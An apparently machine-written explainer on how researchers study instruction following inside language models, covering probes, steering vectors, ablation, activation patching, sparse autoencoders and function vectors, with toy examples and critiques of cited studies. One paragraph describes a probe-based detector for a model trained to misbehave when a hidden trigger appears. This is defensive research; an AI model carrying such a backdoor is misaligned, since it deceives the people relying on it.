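# How language models follow instructions internally, and what happens when they are told to hold a value

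## What it means for a model to follow an instruction

A language model follows an instruction when it produces text that fulfils a request in the prompt. Chat assistants depend on this because it lets developers and users change the answers by describing the behaviour they want in ordinary words, without changing the model itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have begun to look for the parts of a model that cause the change in its answers.

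Suppose we ask Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, "How can I increase my salary?" twice. The first time, the system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's message, is empty. The second time, it reads "You value Stimulation" and briefly defines that value as excitement, novelty and challenge in life. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind, based on 26,334 real questions from users of chat models. If the first answer recommends a certificate and firm negotiation, and the second recommends moving into an unfamiliar line of work, then the system prompt caused the difference, barring chance variation between runs. But the first answer also expresses a value, something like ambition, although no instruction called for it.

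Stimulation in the second run is a stated value, meaning one that the prompt tells the model to hold. Any value the model expresses in the first run is a learned value, which comes from training and appears without such a request. Han and colleagues call these "prompted" and "intrinsic" expression. They take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten that recur across cultures. The second answer could come from the same mechanism as the first, from something the instruction adds, or from both. Han and colleagues report that the mechanisms partly overlap in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The meaning of this overlap depends on how a model is built and on what counts as following an instruction.

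### The parts of a chat model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick a token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

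*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed the description of this process that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

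Two kinds of component do the writing. An attention head works across positions: it gives every position up to the current one a weight, gathers information from those with high weights, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. A layer has many heads, and its attention output is simply their sum, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. An MLP neuron (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward block of a layer) works at one position only. It computes a single number from the stream there and adds its own fixed direction, scaled by that number. In symbols, leaving out normalisation and constant terms:

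$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} a_{t,h}^{\ell} + \sum_{i} m_{t,i}^{\ell}\, w_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $a_{t,h}^{\ell}$ is what head $h$ adds, $m_{t,i}^{\ell}$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i^{\ell}$ is the fixed direction that neuron writes. The head's term can depend on every position up to $t$, while the neuron's activation depends only on the residual stream at position $t$ after the same layer's heads have added to it.

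The words "You value Stimulation" come at the beginning of the text, and the answer begins many tokens later. Each neuron takes input only from its own position, so attention heads have to carry the instruction forward to the answer, in one step or several. An explanation of how a prompt changes an answer is therefore incomplete if it covers only neurons.

Although the components' contributions to an answer add up, they are not independent, because later components compute theirs from the output of earlier ones. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a head in the second layer uses the output of a head in the first. Removing the first head therefore also changes what the second contributes.

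Everything so far holds for a base model, one trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. This training gives the model wide knowledge but mainly teaches it to produce plausible continuations, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, often adding feedback from human raters. The tuned model's input has a fixed layout, the chat template, in which marker tokens show where each message starts and whose it is. The system message usually contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user message contains the request. The layers have no separate channel for the system message and process it as tokens at earlier positions, so any authority it has over the user's text comes from training.

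### Three meanings of the phrase

Researchers use "instruction following" for achievements that have rather little in common.

Following an instruction sometimes means doing a named task, such as translating a word. For these tasks, it helps to separate following the instruction from knowing the answer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) scores each answer both for correctness and for whether it is the right type for the request. On the second score, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would count as following the instruction, even though its answer is wrong. Most of the models in the study gave the right type of answer more than half the time on most tasks.

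Others mean meeting an output constraint, an instruction about the form or content of the answer that can be checked, often by a simple program, such as using no commas, writing exactly fifty words or answering in JSON. *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) describes the ability as adherence to constraints and guidelines from the user. The benchmark IFEval contains 25 types of checkable constraint, and its successor IFBench adds 58 more, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026). A model can fail such tests because the constraints contradict each other. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which works with 36 constraints, excludes nine pairs outright, including one that combines JSON output with a ban on a letter that the JSON keys contain.

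The remaining meaning is adopting a value or a character, as in "You value Stimulation". Han and colleagues also used a role-play version, which describes a person who scores 6 out of 6 on the value. No program can check the result by counting words, so they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, grade each answer on a five-step scale from strong opposition to strong alignment. They told it to judge the intent and actions in the answer, not phrases such as "I value". The grader agreed with human annotators in 91.5% of judgements on 300 items. That is good agreement, but alignment with a value is a matter of degree, unlike the presence of a comma.

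A finding about one kind of instruction may not hold for another, because they require different things from the components described above. Avoiding commas requires a model to lower the scores of a few tokens at every step, whatever the topic. Translating a word requires it to retrieve one item and output it. Expressing a taste for novelty requires it to choose different content over perhaps hundreds of tokens, and no single token marks success. A head that is essential to the comma rule could easily play no part in the other two tasks. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) found only weak transfer between tasks, mostly among those that draw on similar skills. Structural constraints also emerged in earlier layers than semantic tasks.

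None of this rules out a shared component, but researchers have to look for it in each kind of instruction. Putting several kinds through the same test makes them easier to compare. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), for example, tests instructions to output a fixed token, to answer in a given language and to adopt a persona, each when earlier assistant turns show a competing pattern.

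### When obedience looks like habit

A learned disposition is any tendency that training gave a model and that shows without an instruction. Learned values are one kind. The habit of choosing the correct option in a multiple-choice question is another. The definition goes by behaviour, and so does the test: take the instruction away and see whether the tendency remains. (Compliance is a product of training too, of course, but it needs an instruction to comply with.)

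The test is less informative when the instruction is present. One of the dilemmas in the study by Han and colleagues concerns a team leader, Emily, whose colleague Jake is falling behind because of trouble at home while a deadline approaches. Without any intervention, the model recommends a private talk, flexible hours and a redistribution of Jake's work. The same answer under a system prompt that reads "You value Benevolence" would look like perfect compliance, even though the model gives that advice without the prompt. The answer alone therefore can't show how much the prompt influenced it, if at all.

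To separate the two, a researcher can give an instruction that goes against the habit. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model saw every question under an ordinary instruction (choose the correct option) and under a conflicting one (choose an incorrect option). Their failure rate is the probability that the model still gives the true answer $y$ under the conflicting instruction, among questions it got right under the ordinary one:

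$$P(\hat{y}^{\,\text{conflict}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,\text{ordinary}} = y)$$

When told to choose a wrong option on reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model still chose the correct one 95.72% of the time. Random choice among the four options would have produced 25%, so the instruction barely affected the model. At 27 billion parameters, the rate was 4.15%. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.75% to 0.53% and from 70.63% to 1.38% between the same two model sizes.

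The smallest model's correct answers under the ordinary instruction looked like obedience but came mostly from habit. In the largest model, an instruction can clearly override habit, but this does not show which of the two produces the answer when both lead to the same one. The instruction might steer the model all the time, or it might matter only when it conflicts with the habit.

The measure also misses some failures, because it counts only a return to the ordinary answer. In the arithmetic part of the study, the conflicting instruction was to return twice the correct result, and a model that returned three times the result would not have counted as failing. Larger models did not always do better. On the MultiArith arithmetic set, the 27-billion-parameter model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

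Conflicts are harder to set up for values, because a value has no exact opposite the way "positive" has "negative". But Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides, such as Benevolence and Achievement. A researcher can therefore tell a model with benevolent habits to value achievement, and see whether it follows the instruction or its habits.

Even a well-chosen conflict shows only which influence determined the output. In a survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations. One model may likewise produce the same output under two prompts through very different computations. This possibility is the main reason to study a model's internals.

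### Circuits, and evidence that falls short of them

Researchers often call what they find there a "circuit", which strictly means a set of connected components that causes a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, or units of representation, and whose edges are the paths along which information flows between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in very small models that contain only attention layers. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it.

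Much of the evidence about instructions does not identify a mechanism. Often, researchers add a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, and the behaviour grows stronger. Barez and colleagues treat this as a much weaker claim than identifying a mechanism, and they use refusal as an example. One direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, yet the model may represent refusal in other ways which that direction misses. Other studies find a set of heads or neurons that matter for a behaviour but don't explain how they connect. The study by Han and colleagues has "mechanisms" in its title, and its evidence comes from directions and from MLP neurons grouped by the directions they write. It does not analyse the heads that carry the words of the system prompt to those neurons.

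A practical reason for this is that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, while a stated value is expressed across a whole answer.

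## How researchers locate instruction following in activations

Most of what researchers know about instructions inside models comes from five methods, which differ a good deal in what they can establish. Researchers use linear probes to look for a property in stored activations. With steering, ablation and activation patching, they change activations while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into parts that may be easier to interpret.

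A small invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a model answers in English unless the prompt begins with "Answer in French". We record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in some middle layer, and pretend that it has three coordinates instead of thousands. To keep things simple, every question gives the same illustrative values:

$$a_{\text{instructed}} = (1,\,0,\,1) \qquad a_{\text{uninstructed}} = (-1,\,0,\,-1)$$

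The rest of the model turns these coordinates into one score, and the answer begins in French if the score is positive and in English if it is negative:

$$s = 0\,a_1 + 2\,a_2 + 1\,a_3$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how one of these methods can mislead. With that network's weights, the instructed run scores 1 and the uninstructed run scores −1. The first coordinate changes with the instruction but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but stays at zero in both runs. Only the third carries the instruction to the output.

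### Reading a property with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation $a$, in this case whether the prompt contained the instruction:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wa + b)$$

Researchers run the model on many prompts with and without the instruction and store the activation at a chosen layer and position. They fit $W$ and $b$ on some of these activations and measure accuracy on the rest. The function $g$ turns the linear output, computed with $W$ and $b$, into class probabilities.

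In the example, a probe that reads only the first coordinate classifies every run correctly, and so does one that reads only the third. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes synthetic tests in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it. Elazar and colleagues concluded in 2021 that probing accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

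A probe with enough parameters can also score well by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure, called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{property}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

In the original version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The natural equivalent for instructions would be to give each wording a random label. If the probe does almost as well on those labels as on the real ones, it may have memorised the wordings.

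A detector that reads a direction in a model's activations can be useful even if that direction plays no part in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. It distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than a normal one. Its builders used no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour.

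### Adding a direction

To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers can add it to the activation. The most common way of finding one is to subtract the mean uninstructed activation from the mean instructed one. They then add the difference, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream of an uninstructed run:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{instructed}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{uninstructed}], \qquad a^{*} = a + \alpha v$$

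In the example, $v = (2, 0, 2)$. With $\alpha = 1$, steering turns $(-1, 0, -1)$ into $(1, 0, 1)$, and the model answers in French. Only the change in the third coordinate causes this. Steering along the first coordinate alone doesn't change the answer at any strength, even though the probe could read that coordinate perfectly.

But adding 1 to the second coordinate also produces French, because the score becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, even though the instruction never changes that coordinate. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can cause the behaviour, not that the model normally uses it. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may change several features at once, and that a vector found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Another problem is that high strengths can push activations far from anything the model computes on its own, as in the example, where $\alpha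 = 3$ gives $(5, 0, 5)$.

With this method, researchers can average activations over all the tokens of an answer. This makes it useful for studying stated values, which no single token expresses.

### Removing a direction or a component

Ablation works the other way round: researchers remove something from a run that shows the behaviour and see whether the behaviour survives. To remove a direction $w$, they subtract the activation's projection onto it:

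$$a' = a - \frac{a^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w$$

Removing the first coordinate from the instructed run leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, and the score is still 1. Removing the third leaves $(1, 0, 0)$ and a score of 0, so the score no longer favours French. This is evidence that the third coordinate is necessary for the behaviour.

If removing a direction changes nothing, the conclusion is less certain, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting a probe, removing its direction, and repeating both steps on what was left. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, since any removal may do some damage.

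Researchers also ablate attention heads, replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Redundancy complicates both methods. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Some heads become active only after another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would reveal only the remaining 30%.

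### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. Applied to an instruction, the first run uses the instructed prompt and saves its activations. The second uses the uninstructed prompt and records the score. The third repeats the uninstructed prompt, with one saved activation in place of the model's own. A restoration score then measures how much of the behaviour came back:

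$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{uninstructed}}}{s_{\text{instructed}} - s_{\text{uninstructed}}}$$

A value of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the behaviour completely. In language models, $s$ is usually a logit difference, the raw score of one token minus that of another. In the example, copying the third coordinate gives $(-1, 0, 1)$, which has a score of 1, so $R = 1$. Copying the first gives $R = 0$, as does copying the second, which has the same value in both runs.

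Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying from the instructed run into the uninstructed one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse copy tests whether it is necessary. If two heads must work together, copying either one into the uninstructed run does not restore the behaviour, but disrupting either one breaks the instructed run. If each head is enough by itself, copying either one restores the behaviour, but disrupting only one leaves the instructed run intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can easily miss part of the mechanism.

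Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than it sounds. A component near the output can restore the behaviour alone because its saved activation already contains the results of everything before it. (Weight patching, a related method, copies a component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model.)

Researchers can also patch a single direction $u$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

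$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{uninstructed}} + \left(u^{\top} a_{\text{instructed}} - u^{\top} a_{\text{uninstructed}}\right) u$$

Researchers often use an optimiser to find the direction that changes the output most effectively, but the method can then go wrong. For example, patching along $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the first two coordinates, gives the activation $(0, 1, -1)$ and a score of $2 - 1 = 1$, which is a complete restoration. Yet neither coordinate influences the output in normal runs. The patch uses the difference between the runs in the first coordinate to change the second, which affects the output once it moves away from zero.

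| Direction | Probe accuracy | Uninstructed score (normally −1) after adding 2 units | Instructed score (normally 1) after removal | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 50% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third coordinate | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture of first and second | 100% | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture passes all four tests, just as the third coordinate does. Makelov and colleagues found a comparable case in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model had to supply the final name in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the right name is Mary. Patching an optimised direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they split the direction in two, the part that could not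 reach the output had no effect and the other part had an effect of 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore depended on combining the two parts.

This result is a good reason to patch the whole component as well as the direction. But a direction can have a larger effect than its component without being an illusion. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments. Its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the full residual stream at that point (above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) highlights this case and cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. In the toy network, the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is partly a matter of convention, because rotating the axes would give the mixture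 the role of the third coordinate. Makelov and colleagues think their examples from real models are harder to dismiss in this way, since a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

### Rewriting an activation as features

For the methods above, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few of them at a time:

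$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, a + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad a \approx Dz, \qquad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to } 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a feature, $z$ gives the strength of each one, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak features to zero. The standard version trains by minimising

$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises active features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "request for French".

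A feature's name is only a hypothesis, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, regardless of how each feature affects the output. In the toy model, the first and third coordinates always change together, so an autoencoder could represent the instructed state with a single feature along $(1, 0, 1)$. That feature would combine a coordinate that affects the output with one that doesn't.

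Barez and colleagues also note that two autoencoders that start from different random values often share fewer than half of their features, and that a specific feature can replace a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. An inactive "French" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model had lost the instruction. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a feature before treating it as meaningful, by removing it to see whether the concept disappears from the answers, activating it alone to see whether the concept appears, and checking that its effects match its name. They consider probes and other label-based methods more direct when researchers already know which behaviour they want to study.

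### Controls for instructions

A prompt with an instruction is longer than the same prompt without it, contains a command, and mentions the thing requested. If we compare "Answer in French" with no instruction, we may therefore find components that respond to any command. Comparing it with "Answer in German" isolates the language but misses the components that handle both requests in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds what distinguishes the two people but misses whatever makes the model name a country. A study of instructions needs both comparisons. Replacing an instruction with another of the same length also keeps every later token at the same position, which makes it easier to copy activations between runs.

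How researchers construct the comparison can change the result. Zhang and Nanda tested fact recall in GPT-2 XL in two ways, by replacing key words with similar ones and by adding random noise to the key words' vectors. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters.

Paraphrases help to separate an instruction from its wording. A probe trained on "Answer in French" could succeed by detecting the word "French". If it detects the instruction, it should also activate on "Reply in the language of Molière" but not on "Is French hard to learn?" A steering vector can also suit only the prompts used to find it, because researchers often try many layers and positions and keep the vector that works best. They should then test that vector on new questions and on kinds of task they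 did not use in the search.

A random comparison has to match the original intervention in size and location, because removing any five attention heads from the first layer, for example, can damage a model. In a test of OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, while removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how much the choice of heads mattered.

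Finally, the researcher should score compliance and correctness separately. If a model told to answer in French switches to correct answers in English after an ablation, the ablation probably affected instruction following. If the model produces nonsense, the ablation may have damaged it in general. A logit difference alone can hide this damage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can rise just because a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's score.

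### Heads that attend to the right word

Attention heads are especially easy to misjudge because their attention weights seem to explain what they do. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing a model's predictions, and others in which heads with high attention weights were dispensable.

The random-head comparison above comes from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), which tested whether heads with the expected attention pattern cause the expected behaviour. The study used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. For each of four tasks, Xu scored every head by how strongly it attended to the word the task seemed to require. Xu then replaced the outputs of the heads selected by this score with their averages and compared the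 effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

One task used 500 prompts that named two people and their cities, then repeated one of the names and left the city for the model to complete. Pythia 1B gave the right city 49.0% of the time. When Xu removed the five heads that attended most strongly to the right city, accuracy unexpectedly rose to 86.4%. Removing random heads from the same layers instead lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five heads by itself raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

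Xu traced the problem to four of the five heads attending mostly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and only secondarily to the city. On Xu's account, their output to the residual stream competed with the computation that finds the answer. After Xu excluded heads of this type and selected five others, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, as one would expect of heads that help. But the same rule failed in OLMo 1B, where all five selected heads attended mainly to the first token, yet three helped, one did harm and one had almost no effect. Removing the replacements that the rule picked barely changed accuracy. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time.

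The Pythia result is striking, but it is the only clear case of harmful heads in the study. A stricter selection criterion might also have excluded the five heads, which gave the right city 30 to 40% of their attention and the wrong city 20 to 34%.

Results on the other tasks also support the warning. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing the heads that attended to the right name lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.5 points for random heads. In Pythia 1B, removing the equivalent heads raised accuracy by 7 points. No two of the 12 combinations of model and task had both the same type of head as the main cause and a similar effect size. Some effects also barely showed in accuracy. In OLMo 1B, removing heads selected for a task about comparing years lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced the logit difference by 1.98.

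The study tested three base models on four tasks that contain no instructions, so its results can't show how often heads that attend to an instruction are irrelevant or harmful.

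## How a model summarises an instruction before it reads the question

A prompt can specify a task through examples, without an instruction. Given "Q: Japan A: Tokyo Q: Chile A: Santiago Q: Egypt A:", a capable base model will usually continue with "Cairo", because the examples pair each country with its capital. Researchers first found compact summaries of tasks inside models given prompts like this, and later looked for them in models given instructions.

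### Summaries of worked examples

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues ran models on such prompts and saved the residual stream from a middle layer at the final colon. They then gave the model a new question, with no examples or description of the task, and overwrote the stream at its final colon with the saved vector. The model could now perform the task. They called the saved activation a task vector.

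Todd and colleagues built a similar summary in 2024 from the outputs of attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set out the procedure. For each head $h$, the researcher averages its output at the last token over many prompts for one task, which gives $\bar{a}_h$. Next comes a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, in which the answers to the examples are shuffled so that Japan might go with Santiago. The researcher replaces the head's output in this prompt with its average and measures how much more probable the right answer $y$ becomes:

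$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

A small set of heads has large effects across many tasks. Adding up their averages for one task gives the function vector for that task:

$$v = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_h$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model makes the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

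### Do instructions produce the same summary?

Davidson and colleagues applied the procedure to instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of similar length and similar probability under the model. The replacement for "Create an opposing term" could be a string of unrelated tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia ("The adult cattle egret") or an instruction for another task ("Change to past state"). They tested about 50 simple tasks, mainly in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt that contained only the question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

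The vectors for instructions and for examples came mostly from different heads. Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 heads with the largest effects for each. The two lists shared 7 heads in the 3B models and 4 in the 8B models. That is a small overlap but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average. Individual heads also had smaller effects with instructions than with examples, so the top 20 probably leave out more of the mechanism for instructions than for examples.

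Adding both vectors at once usually raised accuracy more than adding either one. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Part of the gain therefore came from a stronger intervention, so the gain alone doesn't show that the two vectors carry different information.

These lists score each head separately, while Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's weights alone, and train the gates to minimise

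$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is smaller when the right answers $y$ are more probable. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, within limits that keep the term from dominating. A positive $\lambda$ therefore pushes gates towards 1, and a negative one pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates with each sign of $\lambda$. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open even when $\lambda$ is negative, and interferes if its gate stays closed even when $\lambda$ is positive. If the gate simply follows the sign of $\lambda$, the head makes no difference.

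To separate instructions from examples, they trained a single set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}(G) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(G) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(G)$$

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French. The researchers fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates were trained to forget worked examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero with ten examples but in most cases stayed well above zero with an instruction. Gates that retained examples had the opposite effect. For plurals, they lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions.

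The separation was less clean in other cases. On plurals, gates trained to retain instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 21% even when the prompt included an instruction. Performance held up on three of the six tasks when the gates were trained to retain instructions, and on four when they were trained to retain examples. The "instruction" prompts also included one worked example, and the objective rewards any damage to the other format. The gates may therefore have disabled something specific to a list of ten examples, such as the ability to compare them. Still, the results on new tasks show that the gates did not just block particular answers.

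A list of "instruction heads" may depend on the random seed used to find them. In the same study, Nam and colleagues repeated their basic fits ten times for each task and model, with different seeds. Across tasks, 84% of heads counted as helpful or harmful in at least one fit, but on syntax and commonsense questions, fewer than 5% of heads in most models were helpful in all ten. A model can apparently do the same task with several different sets of heads, so two lists with little overlap don't prove that it uses two different mechanisms.

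### A summary at the end of the instruction

Function vectors come from the last token of the whole prompt, after the question, so they cannot show whether the model summarised the instruction before reading the question. *Patches of Nonlinearity* looks for this earlier summary, which it calls an instruction vector, in the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector cannot depend on the question that follows.

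The study used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, an SFT version (supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses) and a DPO version (direct preference optimisation, which trains it further on which of two answers people prefer). Its main tasks come in pairs that apply different instructions to the same question. Given an adjective, the model must state either its comparative or antonym. Given an animal, it must state either the animal's typical colour or whether it can fly.

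The experiment uses activation patching. The researchers save the residual stream at the instruction's final full stop. They then run the model on a prompt that contains only a filler token and the question, and replace the residual stream at the filler token with the saved vector at one or more layers. This prompt doesn't include the instruction, so any improvement has to come from the vector.

The study measured improvement mainly by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer has the highest score of all tokens, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. In the 1B base model, the best pair of layers raised the average by 0.17 for flying, 0.16 for antonyms, 0.15 for colours and 0.08 for comparatives. The best gains in the 7B models ranged from 0.01 to 0.13. These gains are modest, and the study does not compare them with the score under the full instruction, so it is unclear how much of the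 behaviour they restore. On four harder tasks, which included spotting sarcasm and counting objects, no single layer or pair raised the average by more than 0.01 in the tuned 1B models.

The researchers also collected 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the vector at the last token. Accuracy was above 98% for every task in both base and tuned models. The vectors therefore contain information about the task, although the probe may have relied on words that most rewordings share, such as "colour" or "fly".

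### Two layers together

*Patches of Nonlinearity* claims that copying the vector at two layers at once has a superadditive effect, meaning one larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, copying it at layer 4 might raise a score by 2 points and copying it at layer 8 might raise it by 3, while copying it at both raises it by 9. The paper presents this as a sign that the layers interact nonlinearly, even though a linear probe can read the task from them.

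Some of the results fit this description. In the 1B base model, layers 4 and 8 together produced the gain of 0.17 on flying, while no single layer produced more than 0.05. Other results do not, such as those on colours, where layers 6 and 7 produced gains of 0.11 and 0.10 separately but only 0.14 together.

The study reports that the effect is statistically significant for all models and tasks, with p-values near $10^{-200}$, but its test appears to contain an error. Each prompt scores 1 if the joint gain is at least the sum of the separate gains, and 0 otherwise. The published figures match a test that compares the average of 100 such scores with 50 instead of 0.5. Under that test, 99 successes out of 100 give a t-value of −4,901 and a single success gives −4,999. Both values appear in the results with tiny p-values. The published figures imply that the joint gain reached the sum in about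 57 of 100 prompts for layers 4 and 8 in the base model, and in about 39 for layers 3 and 7 in the SFT version, a pair the study highlights. These pairs were among the ten best combinations for their task, so they are a favourable sample.

Reciprocal rank causes a further problem because it is itself nonlinear. In a hypothetical case, nine tokens score higher than the right answer, five by less than 1 point and four by between 1 and 2 points. Copying either layer alone raises the answer's logit by 1, and copying both raises it by 2.

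| Layers copied | Gain in logit | Tokens still ahead | Reciprocal rank | Gain in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The logits simply add up, yet the gain in reciprocal rank is 0.9 when the separate gains suggest 0.2.

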